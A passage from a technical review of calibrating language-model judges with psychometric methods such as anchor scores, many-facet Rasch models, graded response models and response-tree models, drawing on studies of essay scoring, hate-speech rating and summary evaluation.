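Here x is the judge's score for a conversation, μ_j and σ_j are the average and standard deviation of its scores for the anchors, and μ_h and σ_h are those of the human scores. The human scores for the 32 anchors average 0.785, with a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores for the anchors average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, its score of 7.5 for another conversation becomes 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879.

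On conversations outside the anchor set, this method reduced the difference between the judges' and the humans' score distributions by about 30 percent. The researchers also tested it on 200 calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents, that they had not used to fit the formula. There it reduced the average difference in the distribution of overall scores from one judge to another from 1.44 to 0.29.

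But matching distributions doesn't make a judge better at telling good conversations from bad, because the conversion leaves each judge's ranking unchanged. Even a judge that scored conversations at random would have roughly the right average and spread after conversion. The best correlation with the human scores was only 0.32. On the flight calls, most of the judges did no better at picking the more successful call than a rule that always chose the shorter one.

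The formula also produces estimates that are too extreme when the judge is weak. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.3, a conversation 2 standard deviations above the judge's average should be only about 0.6 standard deviations above the human average, but the formula puts it 2 above.

This approach requires human scores for the anchors, whereas King's method needs only their order and the assumption that every rater perceives them in the same way. With trusted scores, researchers can compare a judge with human standards as well as with other judges, and some Rasch models use human-scored anchor essays for that purpose.

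### Scored examples in the prompt

Scoring anchors in separate calls does not affect the judge's other verdicts, which are corrected afterwards. Putting an anchor in the judge's prompt along with its correct score is a different technique, because the example can change the verdicts themselves, making the judge's reaction to it part of the measurement.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested giving the judge a scored example on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct one got the highest score. Adding an example raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points from a baseline of about 72 percent. An example from a different category of question worked as well as one from the same category. When they averaged eight scores for each answer, the benefit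 almost disappeared. Accuracy was 81.5 percent without an example and 81.7 percent with the most helpful kind.

These results don't show whether the example corrected the judge's severity, because a judge that scores all four answers two points too low still picks the same winner. The example's score came from a language model, not from people, so it could pass on that model's leniency. In the clock-drawing study, 30 examples with human scores improved GPT-5's accuracy considerably on the best drawings but only slightly on the worst.

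Scores in a prompt can also mislead a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* presented judges with answers described as revisions, along with a score that an earlier version had supposedly received. The score was chosen at random from those below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the information did not reduce the shift in the case tested. A score for a separate example may have less influence, since these scores were supposedly for earlier versions of the same answers.

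*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports that combining vignettes and self-ratings in one direct comparison made people's answers less consistent and less informative. King and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked people to choose the vignette closest to their own situation, and they suggest that people found it hard to keep all the vignettes in mind. That explanation probably doesn't apply to a language model judge, which has the whole prompt available.

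### Choosing the anchors

Anchors are most informative when their quality is close to that of the targets. If every target is better than the best anchor, the recoding rule puts them all in category 7. A developer who only needs to decide whether work passes should concentrate the anchors just above and below the pass mark. King and colleagues typically used five to seven vignettes, but found that two or three well-chosen ones provided much of the benefit.

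A related problem arises in pairwise benchmarks that compare every model with a single baseline, also called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 baselines and found that a poor choice can greatly reduce agreement with human rankings. A baseline that beats or loses to nearly every model does little to show which of those models is better.

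When a developer uses only a few anchors, an error in one anchor's score affects every target compared with that anchor. Averaging the scores of several anchors of the same quality reduces the random part of that error.

Such shared errors can also make the corrected scores look more reliable than they are. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) found that vignettes improved the reliability of personality scores in Rwanda and the Philippines. But it used only three vignettes per trait, so an unusual rating of one vignette would shift many of a person's corrected answers in the same direction. This could inflate reliability just as a shared response style does.

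Another risk is that a published anchor set, such as the 32 conversations, could end up in the training data of later models along with its human scores. A judge that had learned those scores would no longer rate the anchors the way it rates other work.

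## Many-facet Rasch models: separating a judge's severity from the quality of the work

Anchors reveal a judge's severity because every judge scores the same cases of known quality. A many-facet Rasch model can estimate severity from ordinary scores if there is enough overlap in the work the judges score. It also adjusts for how strict each criterion is, so a judge doesn't appear severe just because it applies only the strictest criterion on a rubric.

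Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests. In it, a person's ability and a question's difficulty determine the chance of a correct answer. John Linacre added rater severity in 1989, and Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, demonstrated the extended model on a real set of judged performances.

### Quality, difficulty, severity and thresholds

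The model predicts the odds of each score compared with the next lower one:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = qₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that judge j gives work n a score of k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. The other terms are:

- **Quality (qₙ):** how good the work is.
- **Criterion difficulty (δᵢ):** how hard it is to score well on the criterion. "The summary contains no factual errors" is more difficult in this sense than "The summary is in English".
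- **Judge severity (αⱼ):** how reluctant the judge is to give high scores, whatever the work or criterion.
- **Threshold (τₖ):** how hard it is to get a score of k instead of k − 1. The thresholds usually add up to zero, as they do in *DRIVE-T* (2025), which applies the model to a test of how well people read charts.

All of these are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and the threshold are both 0. For a judge with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores are 0.5, which is a chance of 0.62. For a judge with a severity of −0.5, they are 1.5, or a chance of 0.82. (Both figures assume that the judge gives one of those two scores.)

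On a five-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the severe judge would give this answer an average score of 3.46 and the lenient judge 4.22. For an excellent answer, with a quality of 4, the averages would be closer, at 4.87 and 4.95, because neither judge can give more than 5. The same difference in severity changes the score by 0.76 points for the first answer and 0.08 for the excellent one. The response equation used earlier for leniency and acquiescence could not represent this because it did not include the scale's upper and lower limits.

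Severity is leniency with the sign reversed. If every criterion is worded so that agreement favours the work, the severity estimate also includes acquiescence, and separating severity from acquiescence still requires reversed criteria.

### Overlapping work and the zero point

Suppose the severe and the lenient judge both score answer X many times, choosing between two scores. The severe judge gives the higher score 62 percent of the time, and the lenient judge 82 percent. The log-odds are about 0.5 and 1.5, so the judges' severities differ by about 1 logit. If we set their average severity to zero, the severe judge's severity is +0.5 and the lenient judge's is −0.5.

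Now suppose that only the severe judge scores answer Y and gives it the higher score 50 percent of the time. Only the lenient judge scores answer Z, and gives it the higher score 62 percent of the time. Adding each judge's severity to the log-odds gives Y a quality of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and Z a quality of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Y is the better answer, even though it got the higher score less often.

If two groups of judges have scored no work in common, the model can't distinguish a difference in the judges' severity from a difference in the quality of the work. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the software that most analysts of these models use, explains that there are then infinitely many equally likely solutions. The software reports only one, so a developer who doesn't check for overlap could mistake an arbitrary result for a real one.

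The overlap can be indirect. If judges A and B share some work, and B and C share some other work, the model can compare A with C. Winsteps' *Subset connection demonstration* describes an extreme case in which each person writes three essays and a different rater scores each one. The raters share no essays, but they are linked because they score the same writers. This saves human effort but reduces precision, and it assumes that a writer's ability is the same in all three essays. With language models, having every judge score everything is usually cheap enough.

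Shared criteria can also provide the link. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the documents found for each search query with one another. These comparisons rank the documents within a query but don't show whether one query's best document is better than another's. The model therefore also answered five yes/no questions about each document, such as whether it was on topic and whether it answered the query directly. Using the answers to put all the queries on one scale raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

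Overlap fixes the differences between judges but not the zero point. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves all the predictions the same, so the analyst has to choose where zero is. Setting the panel's average severity to zero hides any leniency that all the judges share. To measure severity relative to people, the analyst can instead set the severity of human raters to zero, or fix the quality of some work at values that people have already established.

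### Nine models rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. The corpus has ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it dehumanizes a group or calls for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. Here q is how hateful a comment is, so a severe rater is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful.

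The scale built from the language models' answers alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The models differed more from people on individual questions. They agreed that a comment dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide only for much more extreme comments than people did. About 88 percent of both people and language models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but only 11 percent of the models also considered it genocidal, compared with 75 percent of people.

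On several questions the thresholds were out of order. The threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the one for "agree". Suppose a three-answer scale has a threshold of +1 between "disagree" and "neither" and −1 between "neither" and "agree". The middle answer then never has more than a 16 percent chance, however hateful the comment is, because raters mostly go directly from "disagree" to "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol found one misplaced threshold on each of the questions about insults and status, and no general order on the questions about dehumanizing, violence and genocide.

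Agreement statistics did not reveal this problem, because raters can agree with one another while all skipping the same answers. On the violence question, the language models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.697 for people. The disorder may come more from the questions than from the language models. The scale fitted to human answers worked better with the answers to all three of these questions reduced to two categories, which makes sense if a comment either calls for violence or doesn't.

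To compare the language models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale. They used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. All nine language models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This gap of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

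In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of intelligence. Among the nine main models, the more severe ones were also closer to the median person. But capability explains only about 27 percent of the variation in severity, and many of the 33 models come from the same few families, so they are not independent cases. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that better judgement could be the cause, but so could changes in training over time or the spread of reasoning models.

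The researchers also reversed the order of the ten questions, so that the one about genocide came first. This made the four least capable of the nine models significantly more severe. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84, a larger effect than many of the differences between models.

### Twelve essay judges with similar correlations

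The hate speech study measured severity in logits, which are hard to relate to a practical decision. Sunkavalli also reported severity in points, in an audit with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers each scored all 2,377 essays three times. The main set was the 977 Brazilian practice essays discussed earlier, scored from 0 to 1,000.

Eleven of the 12 judges scored these essays lower on average than people did. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. But their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves it unchanged.

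Trained people differ much less in severity than language model judges do. On the English essays, the two human scorers' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the scale, while the model judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with one pair of people exaggerates the difference, but after Sunkavalli allowed for this, the judges' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

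A judge's severity is easier to correct than poor ranking. The table shows each judge's root mean square error, in points, before and after subtracting the judge's average difference from the human scores. The last column is calculated from the two before it, because the original squared error equals the square of the average difference plus the square of the remaining error.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
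|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

After correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from the least accurate of these judges to the most accurate. Its raw scores predicted the human scores less accurately than giving every essay the human average would have. That would produce an error of about 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. Some of the error that remains after correction comes from the human scores themselves, which were taken from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters.

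### New versions and hypotheses that failed

Severity also changed from one version of a model to the next:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through the year would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Keeping an old version isn't always possible, because the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the account during the study. All the judges ran on one hosting service, and how it ran the models could explain some of the changes.

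Three of the predictions in the audit plan failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places on an agreement measure that is partly sensitive to severity, but the largest change was 0.029, and random corrections could produce changes of up to 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge, because the test could detect only changes larger than about 0.11.

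Another failed prediction was that a new version could change in severity while its agreement with people stayed the same. Agreement changed along with severity in four of the five cases. A developer who monitors agreement might therefore notice a new version, but would not learn whether scores had gone up or down, or by how much.

The plan's prediction that judges would match the accuracy of a second trained person was also wrong. The best judge matched that accuracy on only one of the four sets of English essays. Repeating the same call didn't solve the problem, since nine of the 12 judges already met the usual standard for consistency (a reliability of 0.80) after one call.

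### Correcting severity with anchor essays

After completing the planned tests, Sunkavalli tried several remedies. The simplest was to have each judge score some "anchor" essays with known human scores, then subtract its average difference from those scores from its other scores. With no correction, the average error across the panel was 191 points. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays and 162 with 30, but only to 160 with 100.

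A straight-line conversion, which can also stretch or compress the scores, reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, had an error of 178 because 100 essays were too few to fit it reliably. None of the methods did much better than 154 because the judges' scores were not correlated closely enough with the human scores. With a correlation of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 180, the best possible straight-line conversion leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or 154.

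The correction has a large effect on pass/fail decisions but isn't always enough. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed by the human scores but failed under Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 anchors cut these wrong fails to 10 percent but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 percent. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, so a judge like this shouldn't decide alone who passes.

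The same anchors can detect a change in the judge's version. Re-scoring 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change between the two Opus versions, required about 100 essays. Anchoring each version separately removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was at most about 13 points in 95 percent of cases.

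Another remedy, aimed at halo, was to score each quality in a separate call. This roughly halved the correlations between a judge's scores that the Rasch model could not explain, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. In a preliminary comparison, the language model judges seemed to show more halo than trained people, but they showed less when both scored the same essays on the same qualities.

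These corrections may not transfer to other tasks. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays a single overall score instead of five scores, their severities changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. This is another reason to score anchors under the same conditions as the work being graded.

### How sharply a judge distinguishes quality

A many-facet Rasch model gives each judge a severity but assumes that all judges respond equally sharply to differences in quality. The graded response model, a more general item response model, adds a term for this:

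P(score of k or more) = σ(a(q − tₖ))

Here σ is the logistic function, q is the quality of the work, and tₖ is the threshold, the quality at which the work has an even chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with quality. Between 1 unit below the threshold and 1 unit above it, the chance rises from 27 to 73 percent if a is 1, and from 12 to 88 percent if a is 2.

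Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used this model to check seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge scored the same work with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They treated the versions as four questions about the same quality, each with its own discrimination and thresholds. They then measured how much the judge's behaviour varied between versions, and what share of the variation in estimated quality came from real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They required this share, called marginal reliability, to be at least 0.7.

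No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but its coherence ratings were too sensitive to the prompt. On generated images, all seven judges had high reliability (0.80 to 0.96) but were far more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Adding detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the prompt, and moving from a three-point to a five-point scale improved reliability. Moving to a seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

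A judge can be highly reliable in this sense and still be wrong. The Rasch model estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that rated every summary by its length would get nearly the same estimates from all four prompts. Low reliability is also ambiguous. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether replies in a conversation were understandable, possibly because nearly all the replies were understandable and there was little variation to detect.

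Choi and colleagues therefore also compared the judges' quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rose steadily with the human score, so the judges and the human raters differed mainly in how they used the scale. For some image ratings, the judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Recalibrating the scores can help in the first case but not in the second, where the judge may be assessing something different from what people assess.

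### What remains hard after removing severity

The many-facet model predicts an average score for each combination of judge, work and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction, so if the model predicts 3.8 and the judge gives a 2, the residual is −1.8. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used residuals to find out whether people and language models have trouble with the same cases.

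The researchers used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 computer-written summaries of news articles, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open-weight language models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. They then averaged the size of the residuals for each summary on each criterion and called the result residual hardness.

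The two estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37, and the two measures of hardness at 0.15 (0.09 by rank). Limiting the comparison to experts and to language models with at least 7 billion parameters raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 but left it at 0.09 for hardness. Better judges therefore agreed much more with people about which summaries were good, but no more about which were hard to judge. However, each hardness measure averages only a few residuals, so it is noisy, and noise lowers any correlation between the two groups.

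The differences between criteria are clearer. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residuals were larger than the median for that group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Checking whether a summary is consistent with its source requires comparing individual facts, which may be difficult for small models. Coherence depends more on personal standards, so people may disagree about it more. Language models could have small residuals on coherence because they all make the same mistake, so small residuals don't necessarily mean good judgement.

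### Errors that judges share

A many-facet model cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose every judge in a panel overrates long answers by 1 logit. The model adds 1 logit to the estimated quality of every long answer, the severities stay the same, and the residuals look normal. Adding more judges with the same bias makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the error.

Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the model as treating each rater as an independent expert. But language models often learn from similar data and share errors, as the panels that passed the same faulty programming comments did. The usual statistics can then be misleading. In the SummEval results, the language models' quality estimates had a reliability of 0.948, higher than the 0.859 for people, but the two sets of estimates correlated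 at only 0.37. If random error were the only source of disagreement, the correlation would have been about 0.90. Most of the disagreement must therefore be systematic, although some of it may lie with the human raters.

Including human ratings is the most direct way to find an error that the language model judges share. Using those ratings to set the zero point corrects only the average error, so the analyst also needs to compare human and language model scores separately for different kinds of work, such as long and short answers.

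### When severity is not constant

The basic model also assumes that a judge is equally severe towards all work, but evidence suggests that this is often false. Many essay judges, for example, showed a central tendency that made them lenient towards weak essays and severe towards strong ones. In the hate speech study, a language model's severity towards comments about a particular target group differed significantly from its usual severity in 82 of 126 model-group combinations. All nine language models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targeted Muslims.

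An analyst can add a term to the model for each such combination, as Sachdeva and Boudol did. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a rater's severity vary from one piece of work to another. They also let the previous piece of work affect the next score, and let a rater get better or worse at distinguishing quality over a session. A judge that scores each item in a separate call has no previous item to influence it, but these terms could matter if a developer puts many items in one prompt.

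In the essay audit, differences in judges' general severity made up 16.7 percent of the variance in scores, and their disagreements about particular essays made up another 14.3 percent. Correcting for severity doesn't remove those disagreements. Estimating them requires several scores of the same essay from the same judge, and even then the model can't show which judge is right.

### Misfit and what to do about it

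Statisticians check a Rasch model with fit statistics that compare the actual residuals with the expected ones. According to *DRIVE-T*, values close to 1 indicate a good fit, values above 1 indicate unexplained noise, and values below 1 indicate ratings that are too predictable. In the essay audit, the fit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Each judge had scored five qualities in one call, and those scores depended on one another much more than the model allows.

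Practitioners disagree about how to respond to such results. In the Rasch tradition, the data have to fit the model. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that a poor fit signals a problem with the questions, the raters or the definition of the quality, and that changing the model would only hide it. Analysts who use general item response models choose a model that fits the data. Choi and colleagues rejected a Rasch-type model because it requires equal discrimination, which they considered too restrictive when prompts differ in sensitivity.

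Rasch practitioners insist on equal discrimination across judges because, without it, which judge looks more severe can depend on the quality of the work. Suppose two judges have the same threshold of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 1 and the second has a discrimination of 2. For work of quality 1, the first judge gives the higher score 73 percent of the time and the second 88 percent, so the second looks more lenient. For work of quality −1, the figures are 27 and 12 percent, so the second looks more severe. Neither judge is more severe in general, and a single severity correction would be wrong for both good and bad work.

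But a developer often can't replace a judge or redesign a benchmark, and fitting a Rasch model to judges that differ in discrimination would give misleading severity estimates. Misfit is most useful as a warning while the developer is still writing the rubric and choosing the judges. After that, a more general model is the better choice if there are enough scores to estimate its extra terms.

Sunkavalli kept the poorly fitting Rasch model, but only as a description, and checked its results against the judges' raw averages. Both methods gave exactly the same order of severity. Differences between essays could not affect the comparison because every judge had scored every essay. A developer with data this complete can measure severity with simple averages, and needs the model mainly when different judges have scored different work.

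## Item response models for extreme, midpoint and agreeing styles

The many-facet Rasch model describes each judge's general tendency with a single number, severity. Two judges can be equally severe and still use a scale differently, if one often gives 1s and 5s and the other mostly gives 2s, 3s and 4s. Survey researchers address this problem with item response models that give each respondent one or more style values as well as a trait value, and estimate both from the same answers.

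### A rating as three decisions

A response-tree model, or IRTree, treats a rating as the outcome of several yes/no decisions. On a five-point agreement scale, a respondent first picks the midpoint or takes a side. Those who take a side then agree or disagree, and finally choose the extreme or the milder version of that answer. Each decision depends on its own hidden tendency. Meiser and colleagues point out that the order of decisions is logical and needn't match the order in which respondents think.

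Suppose Carla and David each have a 0.8 chance of choosing an answer other than the midpoint, and a 0.7 chance of agreeing when they do. Carla then chooses the extreme option with probability 0.3, and David with probability 0.7. Her probability of answering "strongly agree" is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168, and his is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392.

| Answer | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 0.072 | 0.168 |
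| 2, disagree | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| 3, neither | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4, agree | 0.392 | 0.168 |
| 5, strongly agree | 0.168 | 0.392 |

Carla and David lean towards agreement equally often, but Carla's average answer is 3.42 and David's is 3.54. On a statement that both usually reject, David's average would be lower.

To fit the model, an analyst recodes each rating as up to three yes/no answers. A 5 becomes "not midpoint, agree, extreme", while a 3 becomes "midpoint", with the other two answers left blank. The analyst can then apply ordinary item response models to these answers. The chance of agreeing is σ(θ − b), where θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the statement's difficulty. The chance of choosing the extreme is σ(η − c), where η is the respondent's tendency to give extreme answers and c is higher for statements that draw few of them.

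This simple tree attributes the whole difference between a 4 and a 5 to response style, so someone who answers 5 to every statement gets the same trait estimate as someone who answers 4 to every statement. That would be a serious fault in a model of judges, since work rated 5 is usually better than work rated 4.

Later versions let the trait affect the last decision too. Debelak, Meiser and Gernand (2024), in *Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes with score‐based partitioning*, use equations of this form:

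P(extreme, given agreement) = σ(η + aθ − c)

P(extreme, given disagreement) = σ(η − aθ − c)

The weight a sets how much the trait affects the response at this stage. With a = 1, θ = 1 and η = c, the respondent chooses the extreme category in 73 percent of agreeing answers and 27 percent of disagreeing ones. A higher η raises both percentages.

The trait term also protects against mistaking the trait for extreme response style. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, simulated ratings that depended on the trait alone and fitted the simple tree to them. When the ratings were lopsided, the style estimate partly reflected the trait, and more so as the lopsidedness increased. If nearly everyone agrees, nearly all extreme answers are 5s, which a high trait also produces. Judges often give mostly 4s and 5s, so a simple tree could easily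 misclassify a lenient judge as an extreme one.

### Style as an extra dimension

Another family of models keeps the rating whole and adds style values to an ordinary rating model:

P(k) = exp(wₖθ + eₖη_E + mₖη_M + dₖ) / (the sum of the same expression over all the answers)

Here dₖ is the general popularity of answer k, η_E is the respondent's extreme style and η_M the midpoint style. The analyst fixes the weights in advance:

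| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait weight (w) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extreme weight (e) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Midpoint weight (m) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An extreme style of 0.69 doubles the odds of each end point against any answer between them. Suppose a respondent with no extreme style would give the answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 2, 13, 20, 40 and 25 percent. Doubling the probabilities of 1 and 5 and then rescaling all five gives 3, 10, 16, 31 and 39 percent.

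The chance of agreeing has also risen, from 65 to 71 percent, because the agreeing end point was more popular than the disagreeing one. In a response tree, the extreme style would have left it at 65 percent. *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the main difference between the two families.

Researchers disagree about whether extreme and midpoint responding need separate values. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that some models treat them as opposite ends of one dimension. In Meiser and colleagues' example, 477 people rated their own awareness of how they think, and the two styles had a strong but far from perfect negative correlation. Separate values therefore seem safer when there is enough data.

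### Thresholds that vary by person

The remaining approach gives each respondent their own thresholds. It is closely related to the added dimensions. Without a style, the log-odds of answering 5 rather than 4 are θ − τ₄, where τ₄ is the top threshold. An extreme style changes them to θ − τ₄ + η_E, which is the same as lowering τ₄ by η_E. It also raises the threshold between 1 and 2 by the same amount.

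If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an extreme style of 0.5 moves the outer two inwards, to −1 and 1. A midpoint style of 0.5 instead moves the inner two outwards, to −1 and 1, so the middle answer covers more of the scale. Meiser and colleagues treat the two approaches as formally equivalent for this reason.

Free thresholds can also describe habits that the fixed weights leave out, such as a tendency to choose 4. But on a five-point scale they add four unknowns for each respondent, and ten answers provide little information about them. A coarser alternative sorts respondents into a few classes and gives each class its own thresholds, assuming that everyone in a class has the same style.

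### Why the choice of questions matters

An agreement style could have weights of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. If all the statements point the same way, these weights have a correlation of 0.87 with the trait weights of 0 to 4, so the model can hardly separate a high trait from a habit of agreeing. If the agreement weights rise in equal steps, the correlation is 1 and the model can't separate them at all. Reversed statements solve the problem because their trait weights run from 4 down to 0, while the agreement weights stay the same.

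Extreme responding doesn't have this problem on a full scale, where its weights are uncorrelated with the trait weights. But if respondents use only 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is again 0.87, and if they use only 4 and 5, it is 1. The questions therefore need to draw answers from both halves of the scale.

The questions used to measure extreme responding should cover many unrelated subjects. Someone who gives extreme answers to nine questions about politics may simply have strong political opinions. *Validity of Three IRT Models* (Zhang and Wang, 2020) measured extreme responding on 60 nearly unrelated questions from a survey of German students. The students gave extreme answers to 29 percent of the questions on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between students. Nine questions would be too few to measure these differences, because chance alone would give a typical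 student's score a standard error of 15 points, which is larger than the standard deviation between students. With 60 questions, the standard error would be 6 points.

### Tests against outside measures

Zhang and Wang used those 60 questions to check three models, which they fitted to nine separate questions about confidence in one's own learning. The sample was 7,570 students. If a model works, its style values should predict how the students used the scale on the 60 unrelated questions, and its trait values should not.

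| Model | Extreme style with extreme answers elsewhere | Midpoint style with midpoint answers elsewhere | Confidence with extreme answers elsewhere | Confidence with grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style term | – | – | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Added dimensions | 0.65 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Response tree | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

Both models found a real extreme style and removed its correlation with confidence. The response tree did worse on midpoint responding, partly because it counted the answers on either side of the middle as midpoint answers. When only the middle answer counted, the correlation rose to 0.48. The six-class model explained 43 percent of the variance in extreme answers elsewhere but only 10 percent for midpoint answers.

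Simulations, unlike real surveys, can test whether a model recovers values that the researchers chose. Alarcon, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models’ ability to recover item parameters*, generated five-point answers from a response tree and fitted the same tree to them. The model recovered the difficulty of the midpoint decision well. But its average estimate was about −1.1 for the agreement decision, where the true average was −0.13, and −1.74 for the extreme decision, where the true average was +1.58.

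Alarcon and colleagues suggest that missing data caused the errors, since a midpoint answer leaves the later decisions blank. This doesn't fit their results well, because more respondents should offset the noise from missing answers, yet the errors were as large with 5,000 respondents as with 500. An error that reverses the sign and doesn't shrink with a larger sample looks more like a mismatch between the equations used to generate the data and those used to analyse them. The published table also gives identical figures for discrimination and difficulty in the 20-question tests, which suggests a reporting mistake. Their advice to be cautious about the last decision in a tree is reasonable, but the size of the errors is poor evidence against the method.

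Schoenmakers and colleagues' 2023 simulation gave better results for both families, though it examined group averages and spreads rather than question difficulties. The errors were close to zero when the fitted model matched the one that generated the answers.

### How much harm an ignored style does

Extreme styles are common. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) fitted models with and without an extreme style to 1,457 sets of questionnaire answers from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-old students. When they compared all the models together, a model with a style term fitted best every time, and in 80.5 percent of cases that model was a response tree. A better fit shows that students differ in style, but it doesn't show that ignoring the differences leads to wrong conclusions.

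Zhang and Wang's results suggest that correcting for response style often makes little difference. In their data, the correction slightly lowered the correlation between confidence and grades. However, Schoenmakers and colleagues cite a study in which leaving out extreme responding cut the variance explained from 69.5 to 53.5 percent.

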